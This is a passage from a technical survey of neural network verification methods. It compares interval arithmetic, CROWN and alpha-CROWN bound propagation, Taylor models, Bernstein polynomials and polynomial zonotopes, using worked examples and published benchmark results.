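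CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, uses interval bounds for all the hidden neurons and makes only the final backward pass. This can make the output bounds much looser. Suppose we add a neuron r = ReLU(y − 3) to the running example. The backward bound y ≤ 3 implies that r is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives only y ≤ 4, so the new neuron's input range is [−3, 1] and it appears unstable. Its upper function is then 0.25·y, and the final backward pass gives r ≤ 0.25·(x1 + 2) ≤ 0.75.

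LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, computes interval bounds first, then makes backward passes only for the neurons that those bounds leave unstable. A neuron already known to be stable has an exact linear function, so tighter bounds on its input would not improve that function.

In networks with skip connections, several later layers can use the same neuron, so the program must add up all the coefficients that reach a neuron before replacing it. For each neuron, Luna counts the later operations still to be processed, and replaces the neuron only when this count reaches zero.

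### From symbolic intervals to CROWN

ReluVal's symbolic intervals (2018) already stored a lower and an upper formula for each neuron, but carried them forward through the network. Because ReluVal drops the formulas at unstable ReLUs, it gives [0, 4] for the running example, the same as plain intervals. On the networks Wang and colleagues tested, symbolic intervals still removed about 86% of the overestimation. The full tool, which also split the input ranges, was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex, an exact verifier.

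Fast-Lin, also from 2018, bounded each unstable neuron above and below with two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), the same lines that DeepZ uses. When the two lines are parallel, backward substitution and affine forms organize the same calculation differently, which explains why DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same properties.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which allows the two slopes to differ. For ReLU, CROWN uses the lower slope α that minimizes the area between the line and the function, (α·l² + (1 − α)·u²)/2. This area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u is at least |l|, and at α = 0 otherwise.

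Zhang and colleagues compared the largest perturbation for which each method could prove that an image's label would not change to another label chosen at random. For an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN raised the average proven perturbation per pixel from Fast-Lin's 0.00823 to 0.00997, a gain of 21%. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network of the same width, the gain was 26%. CROWN took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin.

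CROWN also handles curved activations. For tanh over a range that includes 0, the upper line starts at the curve's left endpoint and touches the curve at a point to the right of 0, found by binary search. The lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve to the left of 0. On [−1, 1], both lines have slope 0.816. The curve stays within 0.055 of the line midway between them, compared with 0.082 for the chord between the endpoints.

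Singh and colleagues published a similar method called DeepPoly in 2019. LeCates and Wu treat CROWN and DeepPoly as the same analysis.

### Optimizing the lower slopes

CROWN's rule chooses the line with the smallest area for each neuron separately, which may not give the best bound on the output. In the running example, u equals |l|, so the rule sets α = 1 for both neurons. This gives y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≥ −2, which is worse than the affine bound of −1 and the interval bound of 0.

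Alpha-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used this gradient-based tightening in a complete verifier that ran up to five times as fast as earlier ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run CROWN and use its lower slopes as a starting point.
2. Compute how the output bound changes with each slope, using the same automatic differentiation that trains networks.
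3. Move every slope a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, and reset any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint.
4. Recompute the bound and repeat, typically for a few dozen rounds or fewer.

Every slope in [0, 1] gives a valid lower function, so every round produces a sound bound, and stopping early only makes the bound looser. In the running example, if both neurons have slope α, the lower bound on y is −2·α. Gradient descent lowers α from 1 to 0, which raises the bound from −2 to 0.

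The lower slopes can affect upper bounds too, because step 2 of the substitution uses a lower function wherever a coefficient is negative. Take the upper bound on h1 − h2, whose true maximum is 2. Substituting the upper function for h1 and the lower function for h2 gives

h1 − h2 ≤ (0.5 − α)·x1 + (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1.

CROWN sets α = 1, which gives a bound of 3, while any α from 0 to 0.5 gives the exact value, 2. Luna therefore optimizes separate sets of slopes for the lower and upper output bounds.

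The backward passes that bound hidden neurons have their own slopes, and optimizing these can make some unstable neurons stable. Luna optimizes all the slopes together, but only to tighten the output bound, so a round may loosen the bounds on some hidden neurons. It keeps the tightest bounds found so far for each hidden neuron so that looser ones don't weaken the bounds computed from them.

A published bound width depends on the program and its settings as well as the method. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the standard alpha-CROWN program, using 20 rounds and the same step size in both. Average widths were equal or close on most of the 11 benchmark sets. On one set of networks that approximate controllers, however, Luna's average was 43.4 and auto_LiRPA's was 48.5 when both ran on ordinary processors.

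*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes optimized bounds as competitive with linear programming bounds and still suited to graphics processors. Some looseness remains whichever slopes are chosen. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the box formed by the separate ranges of a layer's ReLU inputs. For any weighted sum of the ReLU outputs, some choice of slopes gives a linear function whose minimum over the box equals the sum's true minimum there. But the box usually contains combinations of ReLU inputs that no network input produces.

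In the running example, the upper function for h1 + h2 must hold at z1 = z2 = 2, where the sum is 4. This point lies outside the tilted square of reachable values, on which h1 + h2 never exceeds 2. No pair of separate upper lines for the two neurons can bring the bound below 3, so no method that relaxes neurons one at a time can do so either.

### When to work forwards

Separate lower and upper functions give the tightest bounds when they are substituted backwards from the output. Suppose the next layer contains p = h1 + h2 and q = h1, and the output is p − q, which equals h2. Backward substitution adds the coefficients of h1, which sum to 0, so it never needs to approximate h1. A forward method that stores a lower and an upper function for each neuron must compute the output's upper bound by subtracting the lower function of q from the upper function of p. This leaves the difference between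 the upper and lower functions of h1 in the bound. In affine arithmetic, the error in h1 cancels because p and q share its noise symbol.

Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured the effect on six image classifiers, moving the separate functions forwards and always using a lower slope of 0. For input intervals 0.02 wide, affine forms gave narrower outputs than the separate functions on all six networks. On the network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average output widths were 9.35 for affine forms, 123.84 for separate functions and 1,088.51 for plain intervals.

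For input intervals 0.1 wide, affine forms were narrower on only three of the six. The exact sizes may also be unreliable. The paper tests another version of shared error variables that should match the affine forms apart from rounding, but its width on the same four-layer network was 1.20, compared with 9.35 for the affine forms.

Affine forms are more practical than backward substitution when a calculation needs the whole output set. One forward pass produces a zonotope, which a program can use to bound any combination of outputs or feed into the next stage of a larger system. Backward substitution bounds only the combinations chosen in advance, and each further combination needs another pass.

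Once the hidden bounds are known, a backward pass for a single output takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation. Finding the hidden bounds takes most of the computation. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes CROWN as two nested loops: the outer loop moves forwards through the layers, and the inner loop goes back from each layer to the inputs. The table shows the approximate number of multiplications needed to bound all the neurons in layer k of a network with n neurons per layer.

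| Method | Multiplications for layer k |
|---|---|
| Intervals | n² |
| Affine forms | n² × (inputs + unstable neurons so far) |
| Backward substitution | n³ × k |

If every neuron is unstable and the network has about n inputs, the number of noise symbols is about n × k and the two linear methods need about the same amount of computation. Over m layers, both need on the order of m²n³ multiplications. Affine forms need less computation when there are few inputs and few unstable neurons. For example, in a network with five inputs and 50 neurons per layer, ten of them unstable, affine forms have 55 noise symbols at the sixth layer and need about 140,000 multiplications. Backward substitution for all 50 neurons needs about 510,000, and twice that if it computes lower and upper bounds separately. Skipping the stable neurons, as Luna does, removes much of this difference.

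### A direct comparison

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, ran forward and backward methods on the same networks, each of which has one input and approximates a wavy curve. They divided the width of each enclosure by the width of the range of outputs found by sampling, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect score. The averages below cover five networks at each depth and 100 input intervals of radius 0.05.

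| Layers | Intervals | Zonotopes | CROWN | Alpha-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

CROWN's advantage over zonotopes is negligible at two layers but clear at eight. Optimizing the slopes, as alpha-CROWN does, removes almost all the remaining excess at every depth. At eight layers, however, alpha-CROWN took 4.3 seconds per input interval, about 80 times as long as CROWN's 54 milliseconds.

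Zonotopes took 0.7 milliseconds, but in a different programming language and on a different computer. To account for this, Fingerhut and colleagues also timed two ordinary runs of the network in each setting. Zonotopes took 32 times as long as those two runs, CROWN 256 times and alpha-CROWN 20,600 times. Some of that difference may still come from the software, and a single input is the most favourable case for zonotopes.

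The strong interval results come from the unusual design of these networks. Each network subtracts one half of itself from the other, and neither half has any negative weights. Interval arithmetic is exact within each half, so it loses precision only at the final subtraction. CROWN and zonotopes add an error at every curved or unstable activation, and by eight layers those errors loosen the bounds more than the subtraction does.

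## Taylor models

Affine forms and backward bounds replace a curved function with straight lines, and the gap between the lines and the curve becomes error. A Taylor model keeps some of the curvature by using a polynomial p in the inputs. It also includes an interval I, the remainder, that contains f(x) − p(x) for every x in the input set. The order of the model is the highest degree it allows in p. *Implementation of Taylor Models in CORA 2018* (Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper, 2018) treats interval arithmetic as the case of order 0 and, for inputs that lie in intervals, affine arithmetic as the case of order 1.

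### Where each discarded term goes

Programs usually rescale each input to a variable e in [−1, 1], as in affine arithmetic. Calculations then follow three rules. Let (p1, I1) and (p2, I2) be models of order q, and let B(p) be an interval that contains the range of p.

To add two models, add the polynomials and add the remainders. To multiply a model by a fixed weight, multiply both parts by it.

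To multiply two models, expand the product of the polynomials. Keep the terms up to degree q, and call the rest p_cut. The new remainder is

B(p_cut) + B(p1)·I2 + B(p2)·I1 + I1·I2.

Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, multiply second-order Taylor models of eˣ and cos x for x within ±0.693. The polynomials are 1 + x + x²/2 and 1 − x²/2, and their product is 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4. The new model keeps 1 + x and moves the cubic and quartic terms into the remainder, where they add [−0.167, 0.167] and [−0.058, 0] to the contributions from the original remainders.

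To apply a smooth activation g, split the model into its constant c and everything else, T. Taylor's theorem gives

g(c + T) = g(c) + g′(c)·T + … + g⁽q⁾(c)/q!·T^q + g⁽q⁺¹⁾(ξ)/(q + 1)!·T^(q+1)

where ξ is an unknown point between c and the true value of the activation's input. The program builds all the terms except the last with the first two rules. It bounds the last term with interval arithmetic, letting ξ range over every possible value, and adds the result to the remainder.

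A Taylor model is guaranteed to be sound only over the range it was built for. Neher and colleagues show this by bounding e^(cos x) with the model of the exponential above, which is valid only for inputs up to 0.693, although cos x reaches 1. At x = 0 the bound is [2.339, 2.662], which excludes the true value of about 2.718. Recomputing the exponential's remainder for inputs in [−1, 1] raises it from ±0.112 to ±0.454 and makes the enclosure sound. For the same reason, a verifier can't reuse a neuron's remainder on a larger input set.

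### Two small examples

Interval arithmetic bounds x(1 − x) on [0, 1] by multiplying [0, 1] by [0, 1], which gives [0, 1]. Affine arithmetic writes the factors as 0.5 + 0.5·e and 0.5 − 0.5·e, with e in [−1, 1]. The linear terms cancel in the product, and the basic product rule replaces the quadratic term with 0.25·e_new, which gives [0, 0.5]. A second-order Taylor model keeps the quadratic term, so the product is 0.25 − 0.25·e² with no remainder. Since e² lies in [0, 1], this gives the exact range, [0, 0.25].

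The last step depends on the program using the fact that a square is never negative. Kearfott and Arazyan report in *Taylor Series Models in Deterministic Global Optimization* that an early version of COSY INFINITY, the best-known Taylor model program, computed squares as products of two unrelated factors. With that method, e² ranges over [−1, 1] and the bound goes back to the affine [0, 0.5].

The second example is tanh(a) − a for a in [−0.5, 0.5]. At 0, tanh has value 0, slope 1 and second derivative 0, so its second-order Taylor polynomial is a. The third derivative of tanh is at most 2 in absolute value on this range, so the remainder is at most 2 × 0.5³/6 ≈ 0.042 in absolute value. The Taylor model of tanh(a) is therefore a + [−0.042, 0.042], and subtracting a leaves [−0.042, 0.042].

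| Method | x(1 − x) | tanh(a) − a |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 1] | ±0.962 |
| Affine forms (chord slope for tanh) | [0, 0.5] | ±0.052 |
| Second-order Taylor model | [0, 0.25] | ±0.042 |
| True range | [0, 0.25] | ±0.038 |

A higher order doesn't always tighten the bound. The third-order model of tanh has the polynomial a − a³/3. After the subtraction, −a³/3 alone ranges over ±0.042, and the new remainder adds ±0.011, so the bound loosens to ±0.052.

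The size of the remainder also depends on how a program computes tanh. CORA, Althoff and colleagues' MATLAB toolbox, divides sinh by cosh. At second order, it multiplies a by 1 − a²/2. Dropping the cubic term of that product alone adds ±0.0625 to the remainder, which is more than the total error of expanding tanh directly.

### The remainder is still an interval

A Taylor model solves the dependency problem for its polynomial but not for its remainder. Suppose a hidden neuron h = tanh(a) has the Taylor model a + [−0.042, 0.042]. If later layers compute h − h, the polynomials cancel, but the remainders add up to about ±0.083. In affine arithmetic, the error has its own noise symbol, so it cancels completely.

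Linear layers therefore multiply the radius of a Taylor model's remainder by |W|, just as interval bound propagation does with the radius of every interval. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) illustrates this with the 45-degree rotations described earlier, where the error interval grows as fast as a plain interval box, whatever the order of the model. Solvers for differential equations need additional techniques to control this growth. In a deep network, the remainders from early layers can dominate the bound even when each starts out tiny.

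### Who introduced them

The idea of a Taylor model predates the term. Moore used Taylor expansions with error intervals in 1962, but bounded the error in a separate calculation, which often made the bound much too large. In his survey, Neumaier credits Lanford with inventing the approach of carrying the polynomial and error through the calculation together, around 1980, for a computer-assisted proof of the Feigenbaum conjecture in dynamical systems. Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer published a detailed version in 1984, with Fortran code, for functions of two complex variables. Kaucher, Miranker and others developed a similar arithmetic for functions of one variable. Neumaier thinks their version failed to catch on partly because they wrote about it in needlessly abstract terms.

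Berz and Makino, physicists at Michigan State University, arrived at the method independently and popularized it from 1996 under the name "Taylor models". Their group's version uses ordinary floating-point coefficients and puts every error, including rounding, into one interval. They also supplied COSY INFINITY, a program that grew out of particle accelerator design and handles many variables efficiently. *Efficient Control of the Dependency Problem Based on Taylor Model Methods* (Makino and Berz, 1999) reported that overestimation scales with a high power of the input width, and that the amount of computation rises "rather moderately" with the number of variables.

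Mathematicians still use Taylor models in proofs. *Monotonicity of the first Dirichlet eigenvalue of regular polygons* (2026) uses them to bound the remainder terms of its expansions, and *A constructive computer-assisted existence proof for a Calabi--Yau metric* (2026) runs them on graphics processors.

### Convergence order

The "high power" claim refers to convergence order, which measures how fast overestimation shrinks as the input box shrinks. A method has order s if, for every input box of width at most ε, its enclosure is wider than the true range by at most C·ε^s. The constant C may depend on the function but not on ε or the position of the box.

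Neumaier uses a function that is always zero, 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²), so that the entire width of an enclosure is overestimation. For x in [−r, r], the widths are:

| Method | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.42 | 0.040 | about 10 times |
| First-order Taylor model | 0.042 | 0.00040 | about 100 times |
| Third-order Taylor model | 0.00042 | 0.000000040 | about 10,000 times |

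Interval bounds converge with order 1, and affine forms converge with order 2, like first-order Taylor models. *Convergence analysis of Taylor models and McCormick-Taylor models* (2012) proves that a Taylor model of order q converges with order at least q + 1 under mild assumptions, and gives examples where the order is exactly q + 1.

A high order helps when a verifier splits the input set into small boxes. Suppose a requirement on a network with five inputs, each in [0, 1], holds with a margin of 0.01, and C is 1. With a uniform grid, a method of order 1 needs 10 billion boxes, each 0.01 wide. A method of order 2 needs 100,000 boxes, each 0.1 wide, and a method of order 4 needs about 1,000. Real verifiers split unevenly, and C is often larger for higher orders, so these figures show only the tendency.

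Convergence order also describes behaviour only on sufficiently narrow boxes. Neumaier warns that Taylor models usually overestimate a lot over wide boxes and can be worse than plain intervals. For example, for the function 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1], intervals give about [0.48, 1.11], close to the true range of [0.48, 1.00], but Taylor models get worse as the order rises because the function has complex poles at distance 0.1 from the centre.

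### A good polynomial still has to be bounded

Neumaier and Kearfott object that the advertised order is the order of approximation, which measures how closely the polynomial and its remainder follow the function. But a verifier needs an interval, so it must also bound the polynomial's range.

Evaluating the polynomial with interval arithmetic reduces the order to 2, however high the polynomial's degree. For example, the true minimum of x + x² on [−r, r] with r below 0.5 is −r + r². Interval arithmetic bounds x and x² separately, so it combines x = −r with x² = 0 and returns −r. More accurate higher-order terms do not remove this excess of r². Kearfott and Arazyan point out that a polynomial of degree 2 already achieves this order.

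Neumaier cites a proof by Kreinovich that bounding a range to within an error proportional to ε² is NP-hard. Any method of order 3 would achieve this accuracy, so it would have to solve an NP-hard problem. The difficulty comes from the number of variables. Higher orders are practical with only two variables, and *Bivariate range functions with superior convergence order* (2026) constructs enclosures that achieve them.

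For functions of more variables, programs use one of several imperfect methods to bound the polynomial. Althoff and colleagues use the example 0.1x³ − 0.5x² + 1 on [0, 6], whose true range is about [−0.85, 4.6]. Substituting x = 3 + 3·e, with e in [−1, 1], gives 2.7e³ + 3.6e² − 0.9e − 0.8.

| How to bound the polynomial | Result |
|---|---|
| Each term of the x form separately | [−17, 22.6] |
| Horner form in x | [−17, 4.6] |
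| Each term of the e form separately | [−4.4, 6.4] |
| Horner form in e | [−8, 6.4] |
| e form, after one split | [−3.5, 5.5] |
| e form, after a second round of splits | [−2.15, 5.05] |

The Horner form factors out the variable repeatedly, here as 1 + x·(x·(0.1x − 0.5)), so terms of opposite sign partly cancel before the next multiplication. For this polynomial, factoring tightens the bound in the original variable, though less than centring does. In the centred variable it loosens the bound, because e² no longer appears as a separate term that can be bounded below by zero.

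The linear dominated bounder, which Makino introduced, exploits the fact that on a small box the linear terms usually outweigh the rest. To find the minimum of e + 0.25e² on [−1, 1]:

1. Bound the linear and nonlinear parts separately. The linear part is at least −1 and the nonlinear part lies in [0, 0.25], so the minimum is at least −1.
2. Divide the width of the nonlinear part, 0.25, by the slope of the linear part, 1. The minimum must lie within that distance of the end where the linear part is smallest, so only [−1, −0.75] remains.
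3. Rewrite the polynomial around the middle of the remaining range and repeat.

The second round gives −0.754 and the third about −0.750003, while the true minimum is −0.75. With several variables, the bounder can shrink the range of every variable in the same round. Any remainder counts as part of the nonlinear width.

Neumaier's counterexample is −x1² − … − xn² on a box where every variable lies in [0.1h, 1.1h]. The nonlinear width grows with n, but the slope in each variable stays the same, so with enough variables the second step removes nothing. This happens with three or more variables if the program treats squares as ordinary products, and with five or more if it bounds them exactly. Shrinking the box doesn't help, because h cancels from the comparison.

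A program can raise the order to 3 by finding the exact range of the quadratic part and using intervals only for higher terms. A method called peeling does this by solving up to 3ⁿ systems of linear equations for n variables, although it often needs far fewer. The quadratic fast bounder needs much less computation, but it gives only a lower bound and requires the quadratic part to curve upwards in every direction. It subtracts a nonnegative quadratic centred near the minimum and bounds what is left. For e² − 0.5e on [−1, 1], inserting intervals gives a lower bound of −0.5. Subtracting (e − 0.25)² leaves the constant −0.0625, which is the exact minimum.

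### The dispute over their merits

Kearfott and Arazyan wrote that Taylor models "in principle, do not work, but, in practice, are effective", having tested both claims.

The first test was a polynomial of degree 18 from chemical engineering, whose large terms nearly cancel. On [1.35, 1.37] its true range is [0.0111, 0.0431]. Interval arithmetic gave [−1381, 1384], and a fifth-order Taylor model gave [0.0090, 0.0431], which proves that the polynomial has no zero there. To prove this with interval arithmetic, a program would have to cut the region into pieces about 0.0000002 wide.

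The second problem was a system of equations of degree 4 in six variables, which their own optimizer, GlobSol, could not solve. For inputs 0.1 wide, one component had an interval bound of width 0.59 and a Taylor bound of width 0.53, while sampling found a range of 0.51, so overestimation was evidently not what made the problem hard. For inputs 1 wide, the fourth-order Taylor bound had width 8.49, wider than the interval bound's 6.85.

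Neumaier attributes the pattern to cancellation. Taylor models tighten bounds a lot when large terms nearly cancel, but help little when variables only occur more than once. For 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) on a narrow interval [−r, r], interval arithmetic gives a bound with a radius of about 1.25r, while Taylor models of every order give about 0.75r. For (1 + x)⁴, interval arithmetic is already exact. Multiplying out the polynomial only introduces dependence, and with r = 0.1 the bound from its Horner form is 15% too wide. Neumaier also rejects a claim by Berz's group that Taylor models "offer a cure for the dimensionality curse", the exponential growth of work with the number of variables.

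In *Range Bounding with Taylor Models for Global Optimization* (2005), Makino and Berz conceded that inserting intervals into the polynomial gives order 2, but found the results often better than those of other order-2 methods. They addressed this limitation mainly with the two bounders. Near a minimum inside the box, a function varies only with the square of the distance, so an overestimate of order 2 is as large as the variation, and an optimizer keeps many small boxes that it should discard. The quadratic fast bounder addresses this case. In *High-Order Dependency Free Range Bounding for Validated Global Optimization*, Berz and Makino also describe a test of higher than second order for rejecting boxes near minima.

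Makino and Berz's optimizer found the minimum of 1 + x⁵ − x⁴ on [0, 1] in 17 steps with both bounders, 145 with the centred form, a first-order method, and 12,471 with intervals. They also tested a harder problem with six variables, finding the lowest-energy arrangement of four atoms. They report that their program took 89 seconds and GlobSol, in its standard mode, took 5,833. With five atoms, their program finished in 26 minutes, while GlobSol had not finished after three days.

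The hardness proof concerns the worst case, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that useful problems can be much easier. Neural networks have much of the cancellation that favours Taylor models, since positive and negative weights mix the same inputs repeatedly. But they also have many more variables than any of these test problems, and the number of polynomial terms grows quickly with the number of variables.

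### A comparison on benchmark functions

Althoff and colleagues compared intervals, affine forms and Taylor models on 14 functions with one to six inputs. They took the functions from another group's work to avoid picking favourable ones. For five of the functions, the table shows how much wider each enclosure was than the true range, as a percentage of the true range's width. The Taylor models in the table have order 10.

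| Function (inputs) | Intervals | Affine forms | Taylor, intervals inserted | Taylor, with splitting | Intervals and Taylor, intersected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin (1) | 0 | 277 | 308 | 0.4 | 0 |
| himmilbeau (2) | 123 | 229 | 195 | 0.03 | 118 |
| turbine1 (3) | 243 | 391 | 52 | 5 | 5 |
| turbine2 (3) | 241 | 351 | 104 | 3 | 56 |
| kepler2 (6) | 288 | 145 | 74 | 0.04 | 74 |

The input ranges are wide. The sine's input range is [−4.5, −0.3], most of a full period, and a Taylor model evaluated by inserting intervals gives looser bounds there than an affine form. Plain intervals give exact bounds because the program accounts for where the sine peaks.

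Splitting was the most reliable way to get a tight bound, but it took from 83 milliseconds for the sine to 6.1 seconds for turbine2. Intervals took less than 0.4 milliseconds on each of the five functions, and Taylor models without splitting took between 10 and 124 milliseconds. Intersecting the Taylor model bounds with the interval bounds added at most 8 milliseconds. Althoff and colleagues conclude that intersecting several simple methods is typically better than relying on one precise method. That is good advice when time is short, but the intersection remained far from the true range for himmilbeau and kepler2.

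CORA's affine forms are first-order Taylor models, and the toolbox INTLAB computed tighter affine bounds on many of the functions, including an exact bound for the sine. The bounds in the affine column are therefore often looser than affine arithmetic can achieve. CORA also ignored rounding errors at the time, so its bounds were not strictly sound.

Division caused the worst failures. For a quantity between 0.1 and 0.8, the reciprocal lies in [1.25, 10], but the standard formula for a sixth-order model produces a remainder of about ±64,339 because it divides by a high power of a number close to zero. CORA uses a tighter bound in such cases. Flow*, a program designed mainly for differential equations, had no such correction when Althoff and colleagues ran it on turbine1, and its excess width rose from about 3,300 per cent at order 2 to 28 million per cent at order 10. They think the division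 remainder is the most likely cause.

### Why ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink

Taylor's theorem requires a function to have q + 1 derivatives over its whole input range. Tanh does, but ReLU doesn't have even a first derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

Expanding at another point doesn't help. Near z = 1, ReLU(z) equals z, so all its higher derivatives are zero. A program that computed the remainder from those derivatives would get 0 and unsoundly conclude that ReLU(z) = z, which is false for every negative z.

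A program can still enclose an unstable ReLU in a polynomial plus an interval, because the polynomial in a Taylor model doesn't have to come from a Taylor expansion. The minimum-error line from affine arithmetic gives one such enclosure, with an error of ±r/4 for inputs in [−r, r]. A polynomial of higher degree can reduce this error, but only by a factor that doesn't depend on r. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the best error for any fixed degree is proportional to r. The local convergence order is therefore 1 for every degree, whereas for tanh it rises with the degree.

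For this reason, Taylor models mostly benefit networks with smooth activations. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) expands the whole of such a network to second order, using its exact gradient and matrix of second derivatives at the centre of the input set. If L is an upper bound on how fast that matrix changes, the error at distance d from the centre is at most L·d³/6. A single expansion avoids carrying a separate remainder out of every layer, but a loose estimate of L makes the bound loose. For ReLU networks, polynomial methods instead have to fit the function over its whole input range, for example with Bernstein polynomials.

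## Bernstein polynomials, Chebyshev polynomials and polynomial zonotopes

A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and derivatives at a single point, so it can fail when the function has a kink or the input range is wide. Bernstein and Chebyshev polynomials instead use the function's values at points spread over the whole range, and need no derivatives. A verifier can turn either one into an enclosure by adding a proven bound on its error.

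### Bernstein approximation

The Bernstein polynomial of degree d for a function f on [l, u] is

B(x) = Σ f(l + k(u − l)/d) · C(d, k) · t^k · (1 − t)^(d−k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d

where t = (x − l)/(u − l) and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d. B(x) is a weighted average of d + 1 equally spaced samples of f. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

For a ReLU on [−2, 2], the degree-1 Bernstein polynomial is the line 0.5·z + 1, which CROWN also uses as its upper function. The degree-2 polynomial uses the samples 0, 0 and 2, and is the curve (z + 2)²/8. Both lie on or above the ReLU throughout the interval. The gap is largest at z = 0, where it is 1 for the line and 0.5 for the curve. It falls to 0.27 at degree 8 and 0.14 at degree 32, so quadrupling the degree only about halves it.

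Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, fitted a Bernstein polynomial to an entire neural controller instead of to each neuron. Their method could therefore handle networks that mix ReLU and tanh, which the specialized tools they compared it with could not. It needs only a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves. If no input range is wider than w and the polynomial has degree d_j in input j, the error is at most

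(L·w/2) · √(1/d_1 + … + 1/d_m).

With one input and L = w = 1, degree 4 guarantees an error of at most 0.25, and degree 16 guarantees 0.125.

Because this formula is pessimistic, Huang and colleagues also used a bound based on sampling. They cut the input box into small cells, compared the network with the polynomial at the centre of each cell, and added L times the cell's diagonal to the largest difference. This is sound because each function changes by at most half that amount between the centre and any other point in the cell.

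The sampling was slow. For one ReLU controller with two inputs, ReachNN took 3,184 seconds, while Sherlock, a tool for ReLU controllers, took 41. The proven error bounds were also very loose. On another benchmark, they were about 0.02 for the sigmoid and tanh controllers, while sampling found differences of around 0.0001. For a pendulum controller with L = 874.5, the error bound became useless by the tenth control step, and Huang and colleagues retrained the network to reduce L to 14.7.

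The number of inputs is a harder limit. A polynomial of degree 3 in each input has 256 coefficients with four inputs and about a trillion with 20.

### Bounds from the coefficients

Bernstein polynomials also help bound a polynomial's range. Any polynomial of degree n equals Σ c_k · C(n, k) · t^k · (1 − t)^(n−k), where c_0, …, c_n are its Bernstein coefficients. For t in [0, 1], each value of the polynomial is a weighted average of these coefficients, so the smallest and largest coefficients bound its range on that interval.

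The earlier example 0.1x³ − 0.5x² + 1 on [0, 6] has the Bernstein coefficients 1, 1, −5 and 4.6, which give the bound [−5, 4.6]. The true range is about [−0.85, 4.6]. De Casteljau's algorithm splits the interval in half by repeatedly averaging neighbouring coefficients. The new coefficients are 1, 1, −0.5 and −0.8 on the left half and −0.8, −1.1, −0.2 and 4.6 on the right, so the combined bound is [−1.1, 4.6]. Bounding the centred form term by term gave [−3.5, 5.5] after the same split.

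*BernBRS* (2026) points out that splitting cannot loosen these bounds, because each new coefficient is a weighted average of the old ones. The paper studies networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, so there is no kink to approximate.

*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr et al., 2022) computes an upper and a lower polynomial bound for every neuron in an ordinary ReLU network. The paper proves that the Bernstein polynomial of a ReLU never falls below the ReLU and that the gap is largest at 0, so subtracting the polynomial's value at 0 from this upper bound gives a valid lower bound.

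On [−6, 10], the area between the two functions is 37.5 at degree 2, 28.1 at degree 3 and 16.9 at degree 8. Fatnassi and colleagues compare these figures with an area of 80 for both linear alternatives, which overstates the gain because the tightest triangle around the ReLU has area 30 and the minimum-error parallelogram used in affine arithmetic has area 60. The Bernstein enclosure therefore has a smaller area than the triangle only from degree 3 upwards.

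Polynomial degrees multiply from layer to layer. If a degree-2 polynomial approximates each ReLU, the output has degree 16 in each input after four hidden layers. Each polynomial then has 289 coefficients with two inputs and about 24 million with six. BERN-NN can stop this growth by replacing the polynomials with linear functions every few layers, but this loses some precision.

BERN-NN had the smallest average gap between its upper and lower functions on five of six control benchmarks with two to four inputs. On the first benchmark the gap was 1.62, compared with 3.1 for alpha-CROWN. On a network with two layers of 100 neurons it was 35.9, compared with 77.7, but BERN-NN took 42 seconds and alpha-CROWN took 4. The measure probably disadvantages alpha-CROWN, because it adjusts its slopes to tighten the final interval and not the average gap. Alpha-CROWN even did worse than symbolic intervals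 on four of the six benchmarks.

### Polynomial zonotopes

BERN-NN can represent curves, but its approximation errors don't cancel as they do in affine forms. Polynomial zonotopes combine both advantages. They describe each coordinate by a polynomial in shared noise symbols, plus a weighted sum of further noise symbols for the errors. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, give this example in the plane:

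x = 4 + 2·e1 + e2 + 2·e1³·e2 + e3

y = 4 + 2·e2 + 2·e1³·e2

The symbols e1 and e2 each appear in several terms, which move together when the symbol they share changes. The symbol e3 appears in only one term and contributes a line segment, as in a zonotope.

Polynomial zonotopes can be nonconvex, so the straight line between two points in the set may leave it. For example, x = e1 and y = e1² describe an arc of a parabola. A zonotope is always convex, so any zonotope around the arc must also contain the region above it, up to the line joining the two ends.

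Giving each term of a polynomial zonotope its own noise symbol turns it into an ordinary zonotope but discards the dependence between the terms. The polynomial e1 − e1³ stays within ±0.39, but replacing e1 and e1³ with two independent symbols would give bounds of ±2. To preserve such dependence between sets, Kochdumper and Althoff label every noise symbol, so that matching terms can cancel when two sets with shared symbols are added.

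The word "sparse" in their title refers to storage. An older format stored a coefficient for every possible term up to the chosen degree, or 30,045,015 coefficients for 20 symbols and degree 10. The sparse format stores only the terms that occur.

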